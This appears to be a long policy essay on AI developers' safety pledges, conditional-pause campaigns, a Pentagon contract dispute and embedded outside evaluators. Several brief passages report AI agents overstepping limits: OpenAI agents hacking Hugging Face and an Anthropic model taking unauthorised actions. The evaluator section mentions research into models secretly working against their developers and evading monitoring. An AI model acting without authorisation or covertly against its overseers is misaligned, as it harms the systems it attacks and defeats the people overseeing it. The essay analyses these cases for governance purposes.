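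The new promises leave out the most dangerous case. If several developers are in a close race and even one of them is careless, Anthropic has neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful rivals, so it has not promised to wait. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, companies take the least care when the race is close.

Williams and Freund, of the research centre GovAI, point out another change. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules give different results when it is unclear what rivals are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. In that case the old policy would have kept the strong safeguards in place, while the new one lets Anthropic continue with the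 weaker ones.

Anthropic has since softened the wording. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the clauses don't cover. But an outsider can't check whether a company has strongly considered something, so this wording gives campaigners very little to enforce.

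### The other three pledges

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI ruled out further development of any model that it still rated a critical risk after adding safeguards. In April 2025 it announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly, and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. That check makes OpenAI's promise stricter than Anthropic's clause in one respect, because OpenAI has to consider the effect of its own decision as well as what its rival has done.

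In 2024 Google DeepMind planned to pause development or deployment, or add other protections, if a model was reaching a danger level before the safeguards were ready. In 2025 it revised the plan so that whether it adopted these measures depended partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, but it counted a risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, the promise would therefore not have required Meta to stop, even without a separate competitor clause.

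Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, told Krishan that OpenAI had attached conditions similar to Anthropic's, while Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those commitments entirely". She called the original Google and Meta pledges unilateral, which makes them sound firmer than they were. A conditional promise does at least require a company to point to a rival when it wants to be excused from it.

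All four companies also signed the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for what competitors do. The new policies may still comply with the wording, which lets companies revise their approach if they explain why. But the policies are much harder to reconcile with the promise not to build a model whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds.

### Honest revision or moving goalposts

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. One is that its danger thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high either, and by the time a long laboratory trial has finished, the company has a more powerful model. Another reason is that the US government has shown little interest in regulating safety. A third is that a company acting alone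 may be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main argument in the new policy is that if a careful developer paused while its competitors carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

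Williams and Freund report a further reason, perhaps the best one. Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to adopt very costly safeguards, or even pause, once it declared that a model had reached a higher threshold, so it had an incentive not to declare it. A pause pledge can therefore make a company's safety tests less trustworthy, particularly when the company itself decides what the results mean.

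The critics don't accept that this is an honest correction. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute accused all four companies of a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some have concluded no developer's safety commitments are worth anything.

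Anthropic did not break the letter of its promise, since it had always said that it might revise the policy, and it published the new version with an explanation. But Williams and Freund think it gave people the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct them. The argument about careless rivals was not new either, as Anthropic had anticipated something very close to it in 2023 and rejected it. The difference by 2026 was that its models were approaching the levels where the pledge would become hard to keep. Anthropic acknowledges that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching those levels, as the argument from competition predicts.

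Williams and Freund still narrowly side with Anthropic. As they see it, the company could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and later used the competitor clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the open change because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. However, their own suggestions show that it had other options. It could have stayed competitive while promising a minimum level of staff or money for its safety goals, or requiring its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability.

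A pause pledge can also be useful even if the company never pauses, much as a threatened boycott can change a company's behaviour without taking place. Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to build better filters against questions about biological weapons, because staff treated the safeguards as a condition of launching a model. The new policy relies instead on publishing a list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments", and reporting every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. The reports are a gain for outsiders, but Anthropic has replaced a promise of restraint with more openness, which is easier for a company to offer.

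The rewrite also shows how a company can reduce the penalty for abandoning a promise by amending it early. A developer that ignored its own pause pledge after a frightening test result would face resignations and a scandal, but if it amended the pledge a year earlier, in a long document with a reasoned introduction, it would face a week of criticism from specialists. Campaigners who wait for a breach may therefore never see one. They need to apply pressure when the pledge is amended, although it is hard to interest the public at that point.

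### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

On 24 February 2026, the day the new policy took effect, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and came under pressure to give up a different promise.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. At a later meeting he gave Amodei until 27 February to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

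Because of the refusal, Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon, where it had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defence contractors also cannot use Claude for Pentagon work. This could cost Anthropic more than the contract, since a contractor may find it simpler to buy one AI system for all its work.

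OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" term that Anthropic had refused. It still showed some respect for the norm, because it claimed to have kept limits on surveillance and weapons through other means and did not argue that such limits were pointless. But it took the business that Anthropic lost by insisting on firmer terms.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers to label the company a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other power by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude and bar it from defence work.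 Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review.

The appeals court's reasoning may matter to other developers. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work that the department considered authorised. A government customer may now treat a company's insistence on limits as a security risk, which would make any similar promise harder to keep.

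### Why one promise held and the other did not

Anthropic was in the worst position in the two-company game because it kept its promise while its main rival accepted the Pentagon's terms. According to the argument from competition, it should have given in.

Amodei probably acted partly out of a belief that mass surveillance and autonomous weapons were wrong, but conviction can't explain the difference on its own, because the same leaders presumably also believed in the pause pledge when they made it.

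A better explanation is that a pause would have threatened Anthropic's business more than refusing the Pentagon did. The Pentagon was one customer, and Anthropic could lose it and still train models and sell them to everyone else. A pause would have held back its most important product for an unknown length of time while every competitor advanced. The refusal took some courage, because Anthropic couldn't be sure on 26 February how severely the government would retaliate. But Anthropic could still compete after a heavy loss of government business, and it might not be able to after a long enough pause.

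A breach of the military limits would also have been much easier to see than a breach of the pause pledge. Hegseth made a specific demand with a three-day deadline, and everyone would have known whether Anthropic had accepted it. The boycott of OpenAI that weekend suggests how people might have reacted. The pause pledge depended on test results that Anthropic interpreted itself, and Anthropic could rewrite the pledge whenever it chose. In the terms of the game, r was large for the military limits and small for the pause.

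One might object that these are different kinds of promise. A company that refuses to help with surveillance stays out of something it considers wrong, whoever else takes part. A pause is supposed to make the world safer, so it fails if others carry on. Anthropic defends dropping the pledge in roughly this way, arguing that the risk from the whole industry matters, not its own share.

But that reasoning would also have justified signing the Pentagon's contract. OpenAI was ready to supply the department, so Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI from the Pentagon, and a more careful supplier might have had some influence by staying. The refusal matched Anthropic's attitude to dangerous models in 2023, when it wrote that other companies' risks did not make its own acceptable. It is hard to find a principle that supports both the refusal and the revised pledge, but the difference in what Anthropic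 stood to lose easily explains them.

The military limits were also narrow by the time the Pentagon tested them. Krishan points out that they cover only fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and leave Anthropic free to help the armed forces choose targets. When Bloomberg asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in the strike on a girls' school in Iran, he said that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic had already given up the broader restrictions that would have lost it most of its military work. It could bear the consequences of defending the limits that remained, so their survival is weak evidence that a broader promise would have lasted.

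## Promises to pause if everyone else does

Anthropic defended dropping its pause pledge by arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace. Stop the AI Race, a protest campaign in San Francisco, asks for a promise that gets around this objection. It wants every chief executive to commit publicly to a conditional pause, in which the company stops developing frontier models if every other major developer credibly does the same. In an early invitation to its first San Francisco march, Stop The AI Race (2026) added that independent auditors would check that everyone had stopped.

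Hardly any campaigners for a pause want one company or country to stop alone. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, from Astral Codex Ten, quotes several of the best-known campaigners to show this. Companies often reply as though campaigners were asking for a unilateral pause. Stop The AI Race quotes Dario Amodei as arguing that he can't slow down while America's adversaries develop AI about as fast. That is a reason not to pause alone, but it doesn't justify refusing a conditional pause, which would begin only once those adversaries stopped too.

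In the two-company game, a company does worst when it keeps its promise and its rival breaks theirs. A conditional pause removes that risk in theory, because each company may continue for as long as anyone else does. A company only has to prefer everyone pausing to everyone racing. If companies state this preference publicly, each can also be more confident about the others, which an assurance game requires.

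David Krueger, who spoke at the marches and also grades companies for the Future of Life Institute, describes how an international pause could come about without anyone having to stop first. Company leaders would agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China would do the same, and the international pause would follow.

### From a hunger strike to City Hall

In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, who now organises Stop the AI Race, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to ask Demis Hassabis for this promise. At the World Economic Forum in Davos the following January, Hassabis said he would be open to it, but that international coordination was a major obstacle. The organisers concluded that "public pressure works". The strike may have made someone more likely to ask Hassabis the question, but he answered it four months later and gave up nothing by agreeing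 in principle.

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and two other groups marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) asked the other chief executives to follow Hassabis, as a first step towards binding international rules. Stop the AI Race held its San Francisco march on 21 March. Dada reports that academics, former AI company employees, and members of PauseAI and QuitGPT took part. Landes reports in *SF Protesters Call for AI Pause* that none of the three companies on the route issued a statement in response.

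The writer Robin Sloan joined the next march, on 11 July. He explains in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) that he would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general, but liked a demand that companies "could conceivably" meet. Not all the marchers came for that reason. Trazzi, who had assembled 13 groups, passed on the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from outside the AI safety movement, many of them opponents of data centres.

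By September the campaign was lobbying city government. Trazzi called a march at a few days' notice to urge San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within the city. The march drew far fewer people, according to Torrez (2026) in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. At PauseAI's rally on 21 November, apparently the largest so far, protesters demanded a formal moratorium, according to Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

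| Protest in 2026 | Attendance | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | More than 300 | PauseAI, one of the organisers |
| San Francisco, 21 March | Nearly 200 | Press; the event page lists 189 |
| San Francisco, 11 July | "Low hundreds" | Sloan, who marched |
| San Francisco, 17 September | About two dozen | A local television station |
| PauseAI rally, 21 November | Around 1,000 | One short news report |

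Only the November figure suggests rapid growth, and it has the weakest support. None of these crowds could hurt a frontier developer commercially. They are useful to the campaign because they draw press coverage and get a simple question to people who can put it to a chief executive.

### What the chief executives have replied

None of the leading chief executives appears to have made the promise in the form that the campaign wants.

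Amodei has come closest to making this promise in conversation. According to one invitation to the March event, he said at Davos that if coordination were possible, he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause. In another invitation, Stop The AI Race (2026) reports only that he would "figure something out" if the two of them were alone in the race. The second version is much weaker, and both concern a race between only two companies, when there are more.

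By July Anthropic had a written position. Sloan quotes the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, as writing that if systems existed to verify a worldwide slowdown, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" provided other frontier developers verifiably did so too. Trazzi objects that expecting to do something isn't committing to it. He is right, because a company can abandon an expectation without breaking its word. But the campaign also asks for a pause only if others *credibly* stop, so requiring verification is not an evasion.

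Sam Altman's views shifted in July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own model training and that Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and other chief executives seemed to agree. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now runs xAI, had written "Dario is right", Altman had agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis had said the essay pointed towards the right path. Congress was threatening a crackdown at the time, so the executives had reasons to look cautious.

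They endorsed a slowdown, not a pause. Amodei's essay ranks possible agreements with Beijing from easiest to hardest, and Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, summarises his verdict on the hardest, a full pause, as "unlikely any time soon". In November Amodei went further and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This is a promise to pause whatever rivals do, but only if Anthropic's own beliefs change, and outsiders can't observe those beliefs.

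The campaign has received its most favorable comments from Hassabis, while Amodei has moved away from a pause even as he has become more willing to slow down. The objection that a pause is "infeasible" is about whether others would join, which a conditional promise already allows for. Calling a pause "undesirable" is a more serious problem for the campaign, because a chief executive who would rather keep developing AI even if everyone could stop has no reason to make the promise.

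#### OpenAI's older promise

The organisers also point to OpenAI's 2018 charter, which they describe as committing the company to stop competing if another developer is closer to artificial general intelligence. The clause applies only if the other project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and comes close to success before OpenAI does. The company would then also start helping that project. OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough to qualify.

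The clause is close to the reverse of a conditional pause. A conditional pause depends on rivals stopping too, whereas OpenAI would stop because a rival was about to succeed, and the work would continue in one company instead of two. The clause still gives campaigners evidence that OpenAI once thought a late-stage race dangerous enough to promise to leave it.

### A promise that costs nothing yet

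The obvious complaint is that a company can make the promise and then do nothing. If it is sure that somebody else will refuse, it gets credit for caution with no risk of having to pause.

A company's expected loss from promising is what it would lose in a pause multiplied by the chance that everyone else joins. Suppose there are eight major developers, and a company thinks each of the other seven has an even chance of joining, independently of the rest. The probability that all seven join is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8 percent, so the company risks almost nothing by promising. If each is 90 percent likely to join, the probability rises to 48 percent, and the same promise carries a large expected loss. Promising therefore becomes riskier as the campaign succeeds. The first signatures would be weak evidence that the signers are willing to pause, while the last would be very strong evidence because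 it would start the pause.

A refusal to make this promise is more informative than an early signature. A company that won't promise to stop even if everyone else stops can no longer give its rivals as the reason it keeps going. It has to argue that the pause would be bad in itself or that nobody could verify it. It would be useful to get companies to reveal which of these they believe, even if no pause ever happened.

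The organisers answer the complaint by treating the promise as a first step. exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026) quotes Trazzi as saying that once everyone agrees to the conditional pause, "we can enforce this". He doesn't say who would enforce it. Campaigners could embarrass a company that broke its promise, but the history of pause pledges suggests that companies would quietly amend theirs as the last holdouts came close to agreeing.

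The terms of the promise are also unclear. The early invitation made the pause depend on "every other lab in the world", but by July the condition covered only every other *major* lab. Nobody has listed the major developers, defined frontier development or said what would end the pause. A reluctant company could refuse to pause by pointing to any start-up that had not joined.

### Every developer has a veto

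A pause that requires every company to join can fail even if all of them are sincere. If each of eight developers has a 90 percent chance of joining, and they decide independently, the chance that all eight join is only about 43 percent (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). If the pause could go ahead with one holdout, its chance of happening would rise to about 81 percent.

| Chance that each developer joins | All eight join | At least seven join |
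|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 50% |
| 90% | 43% | 81% |
| 95% | 66% | 94% |
| 99% | 92% | 99.7% |

These figures are probably too pessimistic about sincere companies, because their decisions would not be independent. Seven chief executives who had already signed would put a lot of pressure on the eighth. But a single event, such as a government telling its companies not to cooperate, could also make them all refuse.

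Without the requirement for unanimity, a holdout could overtake the companies that paused, which is the problem the condition was meant to solve. If the holdout is Mistral, which is well behind the leaders, the others could pause for some time before it caught up. If it is OpenAI, Anthropic's pause would let OpenAI win. A better rule might exempt companies whose models fall below a certain capability until they approached the frontier, though someone would then have to measure how capable everyone's unreleased models were.

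### Checking that China has stopped too

The pause would require every major developer to join, including companies that marchers in San Francisco can't influence. SFist (2026) dismissed the idea before the March protest, saying that getting all Chinese companies to agree "seems impossible". Alibaba and DeepSeek have little to fear from a picket in California or from disapproving Western customers, and they probably could not make such a promise without Beijing's consent.

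The organisers say the promise is conditional so that American chief executives would not have to trust China. Their companies could continue until Chinese developers had verifiably stopped. On their view, the campaign would make the companies less of an obstacle to a treaty, because the executives' public commitment would remove one excuse on each side and make it easier for the two governments to negotiate.

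That is plausible, but it leaves the hardest part to governments. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* calls it a "fragile assumption" that the world still has the political capacity to stop. A research centre at Fudan University has discussed a proposal for this kind of collective pause, including the point that a laboratory stopping alone would fall behind and achieve little. That shows some interest among Chinese academics, but it doesn't show that a Chinese company would agree to pause.

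Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, unrestrained Chinese projects will overtake them. He estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

Verifying a pause is easier than it first appears. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so inspectors know roughly where to look. Sceptics worry that a cheat-proof agreement would need monitoring technology that doesn't exist. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that the United States and China could instead give auditors comprehensive access to the main AI companies. This would require no new technology, though it would be intrusive and each side would suspect the other's auditors of spying.

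Inspectors would have more difficulty monitoring research than large training runs. A company could stop training large models while its staff kept improving the methods for the next one, then restart at a faster pace. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. The Stop the AI Race demand covers "developing" frontier models, which could include such research, but the wording leaves this unclear. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter from July, called for work on verification tools because without them no one could know whether the others had stopped.

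### Slowing down alone

While the campaign waited for everyone to agree, two companies made smaller pauses in response to incidents. OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one of which involved unauthorised actions by its Claude Mythos 5 model (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

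On 30 November Amodei announced, without that kind of prompt, that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company wanted time to improve the security around its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. No incident had caused the delay, which Anthropic undertook "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

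Complying appears to have set Anthropic back. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic could also afford the delay better than most, having raised $81 billion eleven days earlier in the largest stock market flotation on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

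Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic stopped one training run but continued the rest of its research, so its staff can use the six weeks to improve the methods they will apply in January.

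The group expects more from a second measure in the same essay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

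Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in fog near the Grand Canyon. The comparison is fair if the purpose is to postpone dangerous AI. But Anthropic gave security and alignment as its main reasons for the six-week delay, and better protection against theft could be worthwhile even if the delay itself changes almost nothing.

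A short, certain delay can be worth about as much as a long, unlikely one. To use invented figures, a one-year joint pause with a 1 percent chance of happening would give an expected delay of 3.65 days, slightly more than the central estimate for Anthropic's six-week postponement. A campaign that raised that chance from 1 to 3 percent would achieve more than persuading Anthropic to postpone another training run. A company can also both postpone its own training and promise to join a joint pause.

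Pausing alone may also persuade others to join. Lifland argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate. If China proved determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. A conditional pause doesn't send that signal, because nobody goes first. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official who opposes a slowdown, made a related point in September when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they really wanted favourable regulation.

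There is little sign that the marches caused Anthropic's delay. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how the chief executives' September statements followed the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Coxon and a summer of incidents. Amodei also rejected a pause in the essay that announced the delay.

### The attack on Sam Altman

On 10 April 2026, three weeks after the first San Francisco march, someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in the city. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who had allegedly also gone to OpenAI's headquarters, struck its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

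The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. One from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. He had also joined the online forum of Stop AI, a separate group that favours civil disobedience, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it answered with a firm yes and that he then stopped posting.

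Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said her organisation vets its volunteers and pursues "democratic change through democratic means". Stop AI had a harder case to make because, the previous November, OpenAI had told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that a Stop AI co-founder was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI says it had removed him from the group in 2025. Valerie Sizemore, one of its current leaders, argued that peaceful protest matters more after such an attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

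Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that constant warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even if nobody advocates violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups and that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. One case isn't enough to tell who is right. A group that believes extinction is a real risk can hardly avoid mentioning it, but the group can influence whether its followers think peaceful methods are still worth trying.

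Sociologists call the effect of a movement's extreme wing on its moderates a radical flank effect, and it can help or harm them. Herbert Haines, who developed the idea in the 1980s, found that donations to moderate American civil rights organisations rose as militant groups became prominent. In online experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that people supported a moderate faction more when another faction of the same movement used tactics such as property destruction. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined mass nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, mostly against governments, and found that an armed movement alongside a campaign made no difference to its success on average. However, it tended to reduce participation, which made success less likely.

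The moderates in those experiments benefited from looking different from the radicals. PauseAI and Stop AI are easy to confuse because their names are similar and Stop AI's founders came out of PauseAI. Elmore says she expelled them because they wanted to break the law. Altman also had no obvious reason to turn to PauseAI as the reasonable alternative, since a lone attacker is not a rival faction that a company might fear having to deal with. But participation seems to have held up, since the July march in San Francisco was about as large as the one in March.

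## When rivals copy a promise

Dario Amodei has long claimed that when one AI company adopts a safeguard, its rivals match it, because otherwise they would look worse to the staff, customers and regulators they depend on. He calls this a race to the top. According to the argument from competition, the opposite will happen, and careless companies will drag careful ones down to their level.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how this works in recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why, and once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and journalists.

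He writes only of "practice X", so readers can't check the story. He also has an interest in their believing it, since the race to the top is also his justification for building frontier AI at all. He does admit that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

AI companies imitate one another. Eleven developers followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, though governments had also asked for them. Companies also seem to copy loopholes. After Anthropic widened the competitor exception in its pause pledge, Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their own exceptions within months.

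### Copying the words or the practice

A rival that wants to match a safeguard can adopt it in full or announce something that sounds like it. Let b be the goodwill it gains if people believe it has matched the safeguard, c the cost of the full practice and w the cost of the announcement alone. Let d be the probability that people notice the difference and give it no credit. The full practice brings b − c, and the announcement brings (1 − d)b − w. The company does better with the full practice when

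db > c − w

Suppose, with invented figures, that the goodwill is worth $50 million, the practice costs $20 million and the announcement costs $1 million. The company will copy the practice only if d, the chance that people notice it has made the announcement without adopting the practice, is above 38 percent. If that chance is 20 percent, the announcement alone brings an expected $39 million after costs, while the practice brings $30 million.

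So a race to the top needs an audience that cares about safety and can recognise a poor copy, and the goodwill has to be worth more than the practice costs. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, did not meet these conditions because outsiders could not tell which signatories were serious.

The best way to recognise a poor copy is to check whether it includes the part of the original that is expensive for the company.

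### Two pledges in one day

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The agents had gone wrong much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that safety also depends on matters an outsider can't learn from the model itself, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every place it uses the model.

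On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators such as METR. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he said they would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. He cited the precedent of bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the pledge the same day.

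Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" for OpenAI's evaluators that day. Within a week, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella had posted in support of embedding.

If repeating a promise counts as copying it, the race to the top had worked almost instantly. But Amodei did not rely on it, and in the same essay he called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment.

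### The evaluators' conditions

Six days later a coalition of evaluators that includes METR published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Developers must not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. The evaluators keep full editorial control.
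2. **Several evaluators.** Each company should admit more than one organisation, covering different risks, and let them publish their disagreements.
3. **Freedom to publish.** Evaluators may release findings and evidence and speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** An unflattering finding must not lead to a lawsuit or the loss of funding.
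5. **Access.** Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Customers' data is an exception.

Some signatories stood to gain. Staff of METR and of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, signed the letter, and both organisations later took on the work at OpenAI. Their interest is no reason to think the conditions are too strict, because an evaluator who just wanted the job would have asked for weaker ones.

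OpenAI set out its own terms on 22 September. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company listed four areas for assessment and seven principles. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but a company could also use the time to soften the news.

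### What OpenAI offered in November

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations. Their assignments differ a good deal:

- **Apollo Research** sends six people for four months to investigate whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Within that run it sets its own priorities.
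- **Transluce** spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, helps OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms, and Apollo and NPR add some details. The table compares those terms with the Forum's letter.

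| | The Forum's condition | OpenAI's pilot | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, incidents, training, deployment and safeguards | A separate, limited topic for each organisation | Partly |
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on further requests | No |
| Workplace | The same spaces and tools, and private talks with staff | On site, but with restrictions on talking to staff and no access to Slack | Partly |
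| Independence | No ownership, significant other business or pay tied to findings | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI approves its embedded staff | Mostly, except perhaps for Goodfire |
| Publication | Limited redactions for specific reasons | Wider redactions; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models | Partly |
| Disputes | Direct contact with the board | Executives, then a board committee, which Transluce can also approach directly | Mostly |
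| Retaliation | Protection from lawsuits and loss of funding | None in Transluce's published terms | No |

The publication rules matter most. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", and nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. Embedded evaluators were supposed to inform the public about models that companies use only internally. Transluce will see at least one such model at OpenAI, but it can't publish any results about it.

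*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which are a little better. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer's account of a skipped test could therefore stay private unless documents supported it.

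Evaluators can, however, report the restrictions placed on them. Transluce will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo can announce that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". It makes refusals more embarrassing because the public learns about them, even though it still can't see what the company withheld.

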